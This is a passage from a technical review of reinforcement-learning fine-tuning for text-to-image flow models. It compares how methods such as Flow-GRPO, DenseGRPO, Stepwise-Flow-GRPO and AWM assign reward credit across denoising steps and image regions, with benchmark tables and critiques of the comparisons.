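½ r |v_θ − (ε − x_0)|² + ½ b |v_θ − v_anchor|²

The first part is flow matching with a signed weight, and the second keeps the network near an anchor, with strength b. Particular choices reproduce the updates of earlier methods, up to overall scale and the weighting over time.

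| Method | Weight on the image | Anchor | Anchor strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | advantage | reference model | constant |
| RAM | normalized reward | original model | 1 |
| DiffusionNFT | 2r − 1 | v_old | β − (2r − 1) |

The best velocity at a given x_t is then

(b v_anchor + average of r(ε − x_0)) / (b + average of r)

if the denominator is positive. Group-relative weights average zero overall, so they average less than zero at states that come mostly from bad images. Without an anchor, the loss has no minimum there. Even so, RVM's default video runs had no anchor, and its image run used b = 0.0001. They presumably avoid running away because they take only one or two small steps on each batch.

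### Scores with guidance on and off

Much of the apparent progress of these methods depends on the model's starting score. Zheng and colleagues report very different scores for untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without classifier-free guidance.

| Measure | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 20.51 |
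| ImageReward | 0.85 | −0.58 |

DiffusionNFT trains and tests without guidance, and it raises the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98. The untuned model already scores 0.63 with guidance, so more than half of that gain (0.39 of 0.74) only recovers what guidance provided. But the tuned model needs one network evaluation per step instead of two.

| Method | GenEval, untuned | GenEval, tuned | Claimed advantage over Flow-GRPO |
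|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 0.63 (guided) | 0.985 | 16.5 times fewer GPU-hours |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.24 (unguided) | 0.98 | 3 to 25 times less time, over four tasks |
| DGPO | 0.63 (guided) | 0.97 | nearly 30 times faster |
| RAM | 0.64 (guided) | 0.97 | about 50 times fewer training steps |

The last column mixes different units. AWM generated its training images without guidance, so 0.24 would be the fairer starting point for it too. A figure caption in the AWM paper gives the saving on GenEval as 8 times, not 16.5.

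AWM's largest saving was on PickScore, where it reached 23.11 in 28 GPU-hours, while Flow-GRPO took 956 to reach 23.01. The savings on FLUX were smaller, at 8.5 times for text and 6.8 times for PickScore. This may be partly because FLUX has guidance built in through distillation, so turning guidance off doesn't halve the number of evaluations.

On GenEval, nearly all of RAM's saving in GPU time over Flow-GRPO comes from needing fewer training steps, so dropping guidance can't explain its speed. Bergmeister and colleagues measured 0.66 GPU-hours per step for RAM and 0.70 for Flow-GRPO, with the same number of prompts and images per step.

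RAM's comparison with the other forward-noising methods is harder to interpret. Bergmeister and colleagues tested RAM with guidance but tested their retrained AWM and DiffusionNFT models without it, because guidance lowered those models' task scores. The table shows the models trained on text accuracy, with ImageReward and PickScore measured on the general DrawBench prompts.

| Method | Guidance in testing | Text accuracy | ImageReward | PickScore |
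|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | on | 0.92 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| RAM | on | 0.97 | 0.44 | 21.83 |
| AWM | off | 0.97 | −0.85 | 20.56 |
| DiffusionNFT | off | 0.96 | −0.97 | 20.26 |

Most of the gap in the last two results, which Bergmeister and colleagues call a severe collapse in quality, existed before training. The untuned model without guidance already scores −0.58 and 20.51, and a reward for spelling gave these models little training signal for the other effects of guidance. RAM's ImageReward also fell, from 0.82 before training to 0.44.

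The retrained AWM also reached only 0.83 on GenEval after 300 steps. Bergmeister and colleagues point out that they used 48 prompts per step, while the original experiments used 72.

Choi, Guo and colleagues used RVM to train an image model on text accuracy, PickScore, CLIP score and HPS together, without guidance. Text accuracy reached 0.95, compared with 0.93 for DiffusionNFT, 0.92 for Flow-GRPO and 0.80 for AWM, but they took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper. Most of their experiments are on video, where guidance matters just as much. On VBench, a set of video quality tests, the untuned Wan2.1 model scored 76.0 without guidance and 83.1 with it. After tuning with RVM, the model scored 84.1 without guidance.

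### How a whole image's score reaches each noise level

All of these methods assign the image's advantage to every re-noised state made from it, in proportion to the chosen weight w(t), rather than to the sampled steps. In the earlier example with four correct giraffes and a smudged sign, the below-average score pushes the network away from the giraffes when the image is very noisy and away from the smudge when it is nearly clean.

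Averaged over many images, credit is assigned correctly, because the average update at x_t depends on how the reward varies among the images that could have produced x_t. These images have different layouts when t is large, but share a layout and differ only in detail when t is small, so the average update at small t concerns detail. Each individual advantage still includes the effect of the layout.

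We can adapt the toy model to show how much this matters. Suppose the finished image consists of d standard normal numbers and the reward depends linearly on one direction. Given x_t, a fraction V = t²/(t² + (1−t)²) of each number's variance remains uncertain. The signal in the update at x_t then equals the noise after d/V + 1 images. A trajectory with T noisy steps needed Td + 1 images, so 1/V replaces T.

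| Time t | Fraction undecided, V | Images needed (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 83 |

At t = 1, credit is as clear as with a single noisy step, because the whole image is still undecided. At t = 0.25, it is as unclear as with ten noisy steps. At t = 0.5, the equivalent number of noisy steps is 3, and it would rise to about 6 if a recorded step of length 0.1 replaced the clean target. The clean target therefore helps, but it can't remove the variation in reward that was settled before t.

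This may be why weights that favour noisy states worked better in both AWM and DiffusionNFT, since the nearly clean states contribute mostly noise. Re-noising each image eight times, as RAM does, averages out the choice of t and ε but not the reward, because all eight states have the same score.

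## 2026: estimating a separate reward for each step

A forward-noising method gives every noisy copy of an image the same score. Several methods from 2026 instead estimate the final reward from the unfinished image. They credit a denoising step for any rise in that estimate during the step and penalize it for any fall. In the example with the giraffes and the smudged sign, the update would then encourage the second step's noise draw and discourage the ninth's.

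In the toy model, the value of a state is the average final reward of the images that the sampler makes from it, and the gain of a step is the value after it minus the value before. If these values were known exactly, the gain at step k would be c u·ε_k, which contains no noise from other steps. Training would then need d + 1 images instead of Td + 1. This is the same number as when only one step is noisy, but here the same images are used to train all T steps. Nobody knows the value of a half-denoised image, so these methods depend on how well they estimate it.

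### Scoring an unfinished image

The estimate that requires the least computation applies the reward model to the one-step clean-image estimate, x_t − tv. The sampler already computes the velocity v, so the only extra computation is running the reward model.

The clean-image estimate is an average of many possible pictures, and its reward can differ from their average reward. Suppose a noisy state leads equally often to a giraffe on the left of a tree and a giraffe on the right, and both pictures fit the prompt and score 1. The state's value is then 1. But the average of the two pictures shows a faint giraffe on each side, and an object detector may find neither, in which case the estimated reward is 0.

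The alternative is to finish the image with the deterministic sampler and score the result. From the same state, this gives a clear image with one giraffe, which scores 1. Finishing every state of a ten-step trajectory takes about 50 extra network evaluations, compared with 10 for the trajectory itself.

This estimate can also be far from the value. Suppose an "image" is a single number, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and only +1 earns a reward of 1. At t = 0.5, a state of 0.05 has a 55% chance of becoming +1 if the sampler exactly reverses the noising process, so its value is 0.55. The deterministic sampler always turns it into +1, so the estimate is 1. Changing the state to −0.05 lowers the value to 0.45 but lowers the estimate to 0.

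In *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat the deterministic sampler's result as an average over what the stochastic sampler could produce from the same state. Their reason is that both samplers have the same distribution of images, but this holds only over all starting noises. From a given state, the deterministic sampler makes a single image, and its score need not be close to the average.

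A better defence is the one that also justifies isolating a single noisy step: people will use the tuned model with the deterministic sampler.

### DenseGRPO

In *DenseGRPO*, Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026) finish the image deterministically from every state of a stochastic trajectory. If R_t is the score of the image finished from x_t, the gain of the step from x_t to the next state x_s is

ΔR_t = R_s − R_t

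DenseGRPO normalizes the gains of the 24 images in a group separately at each step. The rest of the method follows Flow-GRPO.

Like DPOK's learned baseline, R_t doesn't depend on the step's own noise, so subtracting it reduces the variance of the update without changing its average direction, which depends on R_s. TempFlow-GRPO also finishes each child deterministically, but compares R_s among siblings. DenseGRPO computes R_s for every step of a single trajectory and compares it with R_t, the reward from the unperturbed parent.

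This fits one of the ablations, in which Deng and colleagues used R_s alone as the reward for a step, without subtracting R_t, and still outperformed Flow-GRPO.

How they finished the image mattered more. A single jump to the clean image gave worse results than Flow-GRPO. Two deterministic steps did better, and running all the remaining steps did best. Twenty training steps took 11, 13 and 19 GPU-hours respectively, and running all the remaining steps still gave the best results at equal GPU time.

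They also used the gains to change the noise schedule. With Flow-GRPO's usual noise level of a = 0.7, every trajectory they plotted had a negative gain at the second-to-last step. Lowering a to 0.5 balanced positive and negative gains better. Raising it to 0.8 worsened the imbalance at late steps but produced more variety at the start, so they set the noise separately for each step. Before training, they sample many trajectories, raise the noise slightly at steps with nearly equal numbers of positive and negative gains, lower it elsewhere, and repeat.

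Their explanation that a step with only negative gains gives the model nothing to imitate is not quite right. The advantage subtracts the average gain, so the least harmful draw still gets a positive advantage. A more likely problem is that noise in late steps damages the image. The noise left behind by Flow-GRPO's step rule would produce this pattern. The adjusted schedule did better than a = 0.7, and DenseGRPO beat Flow-GRPO with either one.

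The table shows results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. CoCA is an earlier method that divides the final reward among the steps according to how similar the intermediate states are. Deng and colleagues adapted it to flow models. DeQA measures image quality on general prompts.

| Training reward | Flow-GRPO | CoCA | DenseGRPO | DeQA, Flow-GRPO | DeQA, DenseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 4.01 | 3.83 |
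| Text accuracy | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| PickScore | 23.31 | 23.63 | 24.64 | 4.22 | 4.06 |

The gain on PickScore is large, but image quality fell slightly on all three tasks. Deng and colleagues suggest that a more precise training signal also makes it easier to overfit the reward model. DenseGRPO also moved further from the original model than Flow-GRPO did, so part of its lead may come from weaker restraint rather than better credit assignment across steps.

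As evidence that the estimates are accurate, the paper shows that images finished from different states of a trajectory score close to its final reward, and that the ranking of trajectories hardly changes from start to end. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the method trains on differences between these scores, and when two scores are nearly equal, even small errors can be large relative to their difference. The stable ranking does support subtracting R_t, however. If the starting state largely determines which trajectory scores best, the final reward carries little information about what a later step contributed.

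### A trajectory that dips and recovers

Savani and colleagues call their method Stepwise-Flow-GRPO. They plot two real trajectories for the same prompt that both end with a reward of about 0.90. In one, the estimated reward dips at t = 0.86 and then recovers. In the other, it drops sharply at t = 0.71. Flow-GRPO would give both trajectories almost the same advantage and reinforce the steps that caused the drops along with the rest.

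In a shorter example, suppose every image in a group starts from the same noise, with an estimated reward of 0.60, and the final rewards average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10. One trajectory's reward goes from 0.60 to 0.70, 0.55, 0.75 and finally 0.80. There are four steps, so the group's average gain is 0.025 per step. Suppose the standard deviation of these gains is 0.10.

| Step | Estimate before | Estimate after | Gain | Advantage, Flow-GRPO | Advantage, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO |
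|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.15 | 1.00 | −1.75 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The image's final reward was one standard deviation above average, so Flow-GRPO makes all four noise draws more likely, including the one at step 2. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO instead makes that draw less likely and gives most of the credit to step 3.

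This is an improvement only if the drop in estimated reward at step 2 reflects a real mistake. The step may have moved a giraffe out of the frame. It may also have left two good layouts possible, in which case the estimate of the final image is blurred and scores lower even though nothing went wrong.

### Stepwise-Flow-GRPO

Savani and colleagues estimate each reward by taking five deterministic steps from the current state to t = 0, however much noise remains. They report in the main text that one to three steps gave noisy estimates and a worse training signal, and that more than five added little. But in the supplement they compare two, five and eight steps and find about the same learning speed and final reward for all three, so the choice may not matter much. The supplement doesn't test a single jump, so their experiments don't directly support DenseGRPO's finding that a single jump does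 worse than Flow-GRPO.

They normalize the gains of all steps together, as in the table, whereas DenseGRPO normalizes each step's gains separately. On 256 GenEval prompts, early gains were larger than late ones. Separate normalization gives every step's advantages the same spread, which magnifies late gains that may be mostly estimation error. In a direct comparison, the model learned considerably faster with joint normalization, though both versions eventually reached similar rewards.

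Joint normalization subtracts one overall mean from the gains at all steps. Because the average gain is higher at early steps, this tends to leave early advantages positive and late ones negative, regardless of the noise drawn. This offset doesn't bias the first update, but it adds noise. Savani and colleagues also tried removing the offset by subtracting a running average for each step. They saw no significant improvement, so the offset seems to do little harm.

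They compared Stepwise-Flow-GRPO with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in four settings. One used PickScore on its own prompts, and the other three used GenEval's prompts with PickScore, ImageReward or UnifiedReward (a large vision-language model that grades images). Stepwise-Flow-GRPO learned faster in all four settings and ended with a higher reward in three. It also outperformed Flow-GRPO when both used the cleaner DDIM-style sampler.

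The benefit for composition was smaller. After training on PickScore without guidance, both methods scored 0.60 on GenEval. With guidance, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO scored 0.71 and Flow-GRPO 0.68. Most of the difference was in counting (0.70 against 0.64) and relative position (0.29 against 0.24).

With GenEval as the reward, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO reached a GenEval score of 0.87 after 400 GPU-hours. Savani and colleagues compare this with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO with the same compute, which they take from the Flow-GRPO paper. Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 in its full run, so the comparison is evidence of faster training but not of a higher final score.

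Each iteration takes longer. The generation stage took 24 seconds instead of 14 with PickScore, and 136 instead of 56 with UnifiedReward. Savani and colleagues give the slowdown as 1.8 to 2.4 times, but by their own timings the stage took 30 seconds instead of 8 with ImageReward, which is 3.8 times as long. They report that the method still reached a given reward in 20% to 40% less total time, because it needed a third to half as many iterations.

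Stability may matter more than speed for some rewards. Flow-GRPO diverged when trained on UnifiedReward. It also diverged after about 500 steps when trained on a combination of text accuracy and PickScore. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO trained steadily in both cases.

### Does rewarding immediate gains ignore the future?

One objection to using gains is that a step may look bad now but make a better image possible later. Savani and colleagues answer that a trajectory's gains add up to its total improvement, so maximizing the gains also maximizes the final reward. In the example, 0.10 − 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.20, the rise from 0.60 to 0.80.

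That would follow if training credited each step with all the gains after it, but it credits each step only with its own gain. They cite a theorem that such greedy training comes close to the best result when rewards never fall along the way and show diminishing returns. The reward dips in their example, which suggests that the first condition fails, and they did not check the second.

A better answer is that the objection applies only when the value estimate is inaccurate. A state's true value already includes the effects of later steps. If moving one giraffe makes room for another, the true value rises as soon as the first giraffe moves, so the immediate gain gives that step full credit. An estimated value may not reflect this gain, most likely when a single jump to the final image produces a blur.

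One can test this by crediting a step with a share of the later gains too. Numbering the steps in the order the sampler takes them, the credit for step k is

g_k + γ g_{k+1} + γ² g_{k+2} + …

With γ = 0, the sum is the immediate gain. With γ = 1, it is the final reward minus the estimate before the step. The estimate after the step cancels out, so an error in it can no longer push the update in the wrong direction, but all the noise from later steps affects the update again.

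Savani and colleagues tried γ = 0.95. In the example, step 2 would then get −0.15 + 0.19 + 0.045 = 0.085, a small positive credit for the dip instead of a penalty. Whether step 2 should get credit or a penalty depends on whether the later recovery happened because of step 2 or despite it, and we can't tell from one trajectory.

They found no significant improvement over immediate gains. However, they report only this value of γ, which is close to 1. In a ten-step trajectory, the last gain still has a weight of 63% in the first step's credit. Under the paper's step numbering, the formula in the supplement also adds gains from earlier steps instead of later ones. This is probably a notation error, but if the code did the same, the trial didn't test longer-horizon credit at all.

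Tong and colleagues use immediate gains for most steps and the long-term (γ = 1) credit for a few, which they call turning points. At a turning point, the estimated reward changes direction and begins to move the same way as the overall trajectory. In the example, step 3 is a turning point because it reverses a fall in a trajectory that ends higher than it started. Its reward is the final score minus the estimate before the step, 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25, instead of its gain of 0.20. The first step has no earlier trend to reverse, so a separate rule gives it the long-term credit whenever its gain has the same sign as the total change. Here that raises its reward from 0.10 to 0.20. Likewise, a step that starts a decline in a trajectory that ends lower gets a long-term penalty.

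The rule uses the outcome to decide how much of that outcome to count, which introduces a bias. If the steps after a turning point raise the reward further by chance, the turning point gets credit for that increase too. Under the stricter of the two definitions that Tong and colleagues test, a step keeps its ordinary gain when later steps undo part of its effect. Long-term credit under this definition therefore always increases the size of a step's reward without changing its sign. The rule may still help if the steps it selects deserve more weight than their gains alone would give them.

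A batch of 36 samples has only about four to six turning points. The experiments compare the full method, TurningPoint-GRPO, with Flow-GRPO and with the branching part of TempFlow-GRPO.

| Training reward | Flow-GRPO | Branching only | TurningPoint-GRPO | TurningPoint-GRPO, strict definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| Text accuracy | 0.958 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.965 |
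| PickScore | 24.02 | 24.45 | 24.73 | 24.67 |

The differences on GenEval are too small to mean much. On PickScore, a version without the KL penalty took about 700 training steps to reach the reward that Flow-GRPO reached in 2,300, and it was also ahead at equal training time. No experiment keeps the gains but drops the turning-point rule, so it is unclear whether long-term credit contributed anything.

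Flow-GRPO scores 24.02 here, much higher than the 23.31 in DenseGRPO's comparison. Tong and colleagues gave the KL penalty a hundredth of the usual weight and normalized the advantages for each prompt. The 0.71 difference between the two scores is more than half of DenseGRPO's lead over Flow-GRPO, so baseline settings can matter about as much as the method of assigning credit.

Their other results are consistent with earlier evidence on which steps to train. Adding noise at eight of the ten steps worked slightly better than adding it at all ten, while training on only four worked much worse. Tong and colleagues think the four-step window misses turning points in later steps.

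### Adding up rewards along the trajectory

Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment*, start from the same objection to short-sighted credit. Their method, VGPO, uses no learned value network. It jumps from each new state to a clean-image estimate, scores it, and credits the step with a discounted sum of this score and all later ones:

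Q_k = R_k + γR_{k+1} + γ²R_{k+2} + …

These rewards score the quality at each step rather than the improvement since the previous one, so their sum counts the same quality again at every later step. The sum also gives a trajectory credit for looking good early, which doesn't guarantee a good final image.

VGPO then multiplies each step's advantage by that step's Q divided by the trajectory's average Q, to emphasize the steps that matter most. But Q sums more terms for early steps. With γ = 0.9, for example, the first of ten steps gets 6.5 times the weight of the last even if every score is identical. Much of this weighting is therefore a fixed preference for early steps, like TempFlow-GRPO's noise weights, rather than a measure of importance.

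A second change deals with groups whose scores are nearly equal. Writing m and s for the group's mean and standard deviation of Q, and leaving out the weight, the advantage is

((1 + ks)Q − m)/s = (Q − m)/s + kQ

where k is a constant. The extra term kQ keeps the update from vanishing when all the images score alike. But if scores are positive, it also makes every noise draw more likely, good or bad, and subtracting a baseline was supposed to prevent that.

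Shao and colleagues tested the per-step credit and the new advantage, separately and together, on text rendering without a KL penalty. Text accuracy was 0.93 for Flow-GRPO, 0.94 with either change alone and 0.95 with both. DeQA rose from 3.66 to 3.86 with the per-step credit, 3.88 with the new advantage and 3.98 with both. On GenEval, the full method scored 0.97 with a DeQA of 3.45, while Flow-GRPO scored 0.95 with a DeQA of 2.77. VGPO therefore limits the damage to image quality, but the per-step credit accounts for only part of that effect.

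VGPO does better than Flow-GRPO with one-jump estimates, which is surprising because DenseGRPO did worse with them. VGPO may do better because each of its sums includes the scores of later, clearer images and of the finished image, so a single blurred estimate has less influence.

### Learning to predict the final reward

A network can learn the value directly. If it is trained to minimize squared error on many noisy states paired with the rewards of the images they became, its best prediction for each state is the average final reward from that state. It would predict 1 for the undecided giraffe, and 0.55 for the single-number state if trained on that sampler. Researchers call such a network a critic, and DPOK's learned baseline was one.

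Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, build the critic from a copy of the image model, adding small layers that output a single number. A diffusion model already works on noisy states, whereas other critics score clean-image estimates, which at early steps are blurry and unlike the images ordinary image-scoring networks were trained on. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training with this critic reached an HPS score of 0.391, compared with 0.332 to 0.361 for critics built from three image-scoring networks. Computing the values took 10 seconds instead of 28 to 35.

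A critic that starts out wrong can give the image model a bad training signal, so the critic is first trained alone for a few iterations. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.54 on GenEval without this stage, 0.64 with 15 iterations, and 0.59 with 100. Giving the critic's final layers the state's noise level as an input also improved the results.

The method trains with PPO on one image per prompt, because the critic provides the comparison that would otherwise come from a group of images. For the table, both methods generated the same number of images of each kind on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, without guidance. The last two rows come from runs trained on CLIP score, HPS and GenEval together.

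| Score | GRPO | PPO with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| HPS, trained alone | 0.360 | 0.364 |
| GenEval, trained alone | 0.962 | 0.976 |
| Text accuracy, trained alone | 0.565 | 0.588 |
| HPS, trained on three rewards | 0.339 | 0.313 |
| GenEval, trained on three rewards | 0.771 | 0.924 |

The critic's advantage is small when the model is trained on one reward at a time, and the comparison doesn't account for the extra computation of training a second network. The text accuracy of 0.588 is about what the untuned model achieves with guidance. With three rewards, the critic did much better on GenEval but worse on HPS, so it seems to have balanced the two differently.

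After training, the critic can also steer sampling. Its gradient gives the direction in which to change a noisy state to raise the predicted reward, and adding this gradient to the sampler's prediction improved images from the tuned models. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one steered image scored higher than the best of several ordinary ones, but on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium it didn't.

The effect of a critic's errors depends on where its predictions enter the advantage formula. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) computes the advantage as the final reward minus the critic's value for the state before the step. The value is then only a baseline, so a bad prediction adds noise but no bias. However, the noise from later steps remains. Replacing the final reward with the critic's value for the state after the step would remove that noise, but any error in that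 value would then bias what the model learns.

### Credit by image region

Even a correct score for each step applies to the whole picture. If a step improves the giraffes but smudges the sign, its score combines both effects. Recent image models process a picture as a grid of patches, called tokens, so an update can also assign different credit to different parts of the picture.

In *SGA-Flow-GRPO*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make two changes to Flow-GRPO. They calculate a separate probability ratio for each token, and they multiply the image's advantage by a credit map with values between 0 and 1. They compute the map from the gradient of a differentiable reward with respect to the image. They found that the largest gradients often fell on regions irrelevant to the prompt, so the map gives more weight to regions with small gradients. GenEval has no usable gradient, so they use PickScore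 and ImageReward to compute the map even when GenEval is the only training reward.

The method reached 0.95 on GenEval after 1,800 training steps, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.92 after 4,800. But in the ablation, most of the speedup came from the separate ratios. Adding the credit map hardly changed the speed, though it improved the final score. On the first update from a batch, every ratio is 1, so splitting the ratio by token changes at most the scale of the gradient. The speedup must therefore come from that scale or from later updates, where clipping can now act on one token without affecting the others, and neither effect is a form of credit assignment. The credit map also can't reward one region and penalize another, because it only shrinks an advantage that has the same sign everywhere.

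Giving regions advantages of opposite sign requires a separate score for each region. In *SpatialFlow-GRPO* (2026), a method for image editing, a reward model marks the regions that an instruction affects and scores each one. The method compares matching regions across images and also keeps a score for overall quality.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, apply the idea to text in images. In one example, an image with a malformed subtitle gets a higher overall score than one with a correct subtitle, so ordinary training reinforces the malformed letters and discourages the good ones. Their reward model, TextDART, finds each piece of text and gives separate scores for its wording and letter shapes. Their training method, SCANNER, compares each requested phrase with the same phrase in the other images of the group and applies the resulting advantage only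 to the tokens where the phrase appears.

At the noisiest steps, the position of the text isn't settled yet, so a region of the finished picture means little. SCANNER therefore starts with the advantage of the whole image and shifts to the regional ones as the noise decreases. A misspelled word counts against the whole picture while the layout is still forming, and only against its own region by the last trained step. Hu and colleagues report better wording and letter shapes than earlier methods.

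## 2026: experiments on why the methods differ

Forward-noising methods usually train much faster than Flow-GRPO, even though they don't divide credit between steps or regions. They also learn from finished images, usually generate those images with a deterministic sampler and without guidance, and weight the noise levels differently. In 2026, while some researchers were dividing credit more finely, several groups tried to find out which of these differences matters.

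### Varying the loss, the probability estimate and the sampler

Choi and colleagues treat a training method as a combination of a loss, a way of estimating an image's probability, and a sampler. The trajectory estimate adds up the log-probabilities of the recorded steps, so it needs a stochastic sampler. The finished-image estimate works with any sampler. Like AWM, it uses the flow-matching error on re-noised copies of the image:

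log p(x_0) ≈ −E[w(t) |v_θ(x_t) − (ε − x_0)|²] + constant

The experiments used four losses. The first was GRPO, and the second was a plain policy gradient without clipping or division by the standard deviation. The third, a "proximal" loss, added a penalty for moving away from the model that generated the images. The fourth was a regression loss that trained the log of the probability ratio to match the advantage. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after training on GenEval.

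| Loss | Probability estimate | Sampler | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Trajectory | Stochastic | 0.92 | 21.39 |
| Plain | Trajectory | Stochastic, with guidance | 0.95 | 22.48 |
| Plain | Finished image | Stochastic | 0.90 | 22.00 |
| Plain | Finished image | Deterministic | 0.96 | 22.77 |
| Proximal | Finished image | Stochastic | 0.96 | 23.25 |
| Proximal | Finished image | Deterministic | 0.96 | 22.85 |
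| Regression | Finished image | Stochastic | 0.94 | 22.79 |
| Regression | Finished image | Deterministic | 0.96 | 22.97 |
| GRPO | Finished image | Deterministic | 0.94 | 22.45 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that the probability estimate matters most, but the final scores alone don't show this. Only one pair of runs differs only in the estimate (both use the plain loss and stochastic sampler, without guidance), and in that pair the finished-image estimate scored 0.02 lower on GenEval. Replacing the plain loss with the proximal one, with the same estimate and sampler, raised the score by 0.06. The PickScore differences are harder to interpret because repeated runs of the same method varied by about 0.3.

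The main argument for the finished-image estimate is its speed. With the deterministic sampler, it reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in about 90 GPU-hours, while Flow-GRPO took 423, which gives the paper its headline speedup of 4.6 times. With the stochastic sampler, it was only 1.24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. Training took a similar number of prompts with either sampler, but the stochastic sampler used 40 network evaluations per image and the deterministic one used 10.

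Most of the saving in GPU time therefore comes from the sampler, although that sampler is usable only with the finished-image estimate. The estimate probably also helps by itself, because the run with 40 evaluations per image finished sooner than Flow-GRPO, which used only about 20 per image (ten guided steps). Choi and colleagues used the plain step rule that leaves noise in the image, and one of the cleaner stochastic samplers might have needed fewer than 40 steps.

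Other choices matter too. DiffusionNFT also learns from finished images and uses ten deterministic steps, but it took about twice as long to reach 0.95. One difference is that Choi and colleagues updated the network twice on each batch of images, while DiffusionNFT updated it once. AWM, which also learns from finished images, reached only 0.89 in their tests.

The abstract reports an improvement from 0.24, again the unguided starting score, to 0.95. But according to the appendix, the GenEval tests used guidance. If so, the matching starting score is 0.63.

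The accuracy of the probability estimate also seems to have mattered little. The standard bound on an image's log-probability uses the weight w(t) = (1−t)/t, and this was the only weight that failed to train stably. A constant weight and DiffusionNFT's self-scaling weight both worked. Estimating the error at a single random time did about as well as averaging over all the times, although it is much noisier. However, the runs with averaging made half as many updates per batch.

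### Two estimates of the same direction

Xu and colleagues explain the gap by the variance of the update. They start from a whole trajectory in continuous time. Such a trajectory has no probability density, but if two samplers add the same amount of noise, Girsanov's theorem gives the ratio of the probabilities that they assign to it. Using this ratio to maximize the expected advantage leads to an update that multiplies the advantage by each noise draw, as Flow-GRPO does. Xu and colleagues then prove that the reward part of this update has the same average as following the gradient of

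−E[ ∫ (1+η) (v_θ − v_old) · ∇V_t(x_t) dt ]

Here V_t(x) is the average advantage of the images the sampler makes from state x. Its gradient, the value gradient, is the direction in which a small change to the state would improve the image fastest. η is the sampler's noise variance relative to exact reversal, and the minus sign appears because the sampler steps against the velocity. The proof assumes that the network has barely changed since it generated the images.

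On this account, the two families differ mainly in how they estimate the value gradient from one image. Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO, TempFlow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard use the noise ε_t drawn at the step, whose width is s:

A ε_t / s

AWM and DiffusionNFT use the difference between the finished image and the clean-image estimate x̂_0:

A (1−t)(x_0 − x̂_0) / t²

Both versions move the state towards whatever distinguishes a good image. The step-noise version uses the direction of the random noise added at each step, which may have had little effect on the result. The finished-image version uses the difference between the finished image and the network's prediction.

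Suppose an "image" is a single standard normal number and its advantage equals its value. At t = 0.5, with exact reversal, the true value gradient is 1. For a state of 0, the finished-image estimate has a variance of 2. With 40 steps, the step-noise estimate has a variance of about 11, because dividing by a narrow step's width magnifies variation in the advantage that the step didn't cause.

Xu and colleagues measured the difference on real images by generating 128 trajectories for each of four prompts, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore, 40 steps and exact reversal. The step-noise estimate had 13.8 times the variance of the finished-image estimate.

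The variance of the step-noise estimate is roughly proportional to 1/(ηh), where h is the step length. Training uses ten steps instead of the 40 used here, so each step is four times as long, which lowers the estimate's variance. Training also uses less than a quarter of the noise variance, which raises the estimate's variance. The two changes almost cancel, so the gap in training may be of a similar size.

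However, the advantage in a whole update is probably smaller than 13.8 times, because that figure is for estimates at individual states, and an update adds up many states. The errors from step noise are nearly independent from one step to the next, so they partly cancel in the sum. Finished-image estimates along one trajectory all use the same image and score, so their errors cancel less.

*Reward Score Matching*, an April 2026 paper by Lee, Chang and colleagues, gives another unifying account, based on scores of noisy images instead of trajectories. Xu and colleagues say that it connects several reward-based training losses, and that their own account also derives AWM and DiffusionNFT from the same policy gradient as Flow-GRPO.

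### Averaging over the group

The finished-image estimate can in principle use more than one image. Many images could have produced the same noisy state, and the value gradient is an average over all of them. Xu and colleagues approximate this average with the other images in the group. For a state x_t, image i gets a weight proportional to

exp(−|x_t − (1−t)x_0^i|² / (2b t²))

With b = 1, this is how likely the noising process is to turn image i into x_t. The group average is then unbiased under exact reversal and never has higher variance than the single-image estimate. In the same measurement, it cut the variance by another 67.5%.

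This two-thirds reduction in variance is surprisingly large. If two images in a group, each with 65,536 numbers, differ by about 1 per number, then at t = 0.9 the second image gets around e^−400 of the weight of the state's own image. The group average is then effectively the single-image estimate, except very close to pure noise. For the reduction to be this large, either the images must be far more alike than this or the noisiest states must count heavily in the measurement.

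Xu and colleagues found b = 1 awkward to train with because the weights can change abruptly from one step to the next. They instead used b of about 33, which spreads the weights more evenly but introduces bias and loses some of the variance reduction. They also generated the training images with only 0.5% of the noise variance of exact reversal. Their final method meets neither condition of the proof, so its results are only indirect evidence about the theory.

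### Lower variance was not enough

The most informative training experiment compares three updates on PickScore. The step-noise update trained successfully with its original weights. The finished-image update has lower variance, but it became unstable and failed with the weights derived from the theory. With AWM's weights, it trained much faster than the step-noise update.

The theoretical weights contain the factor (1−t)/t, which Choi and colleagues also couldn't train with. Xu and colleagues conclude from such cases that weights must stay bounded at every noise level.

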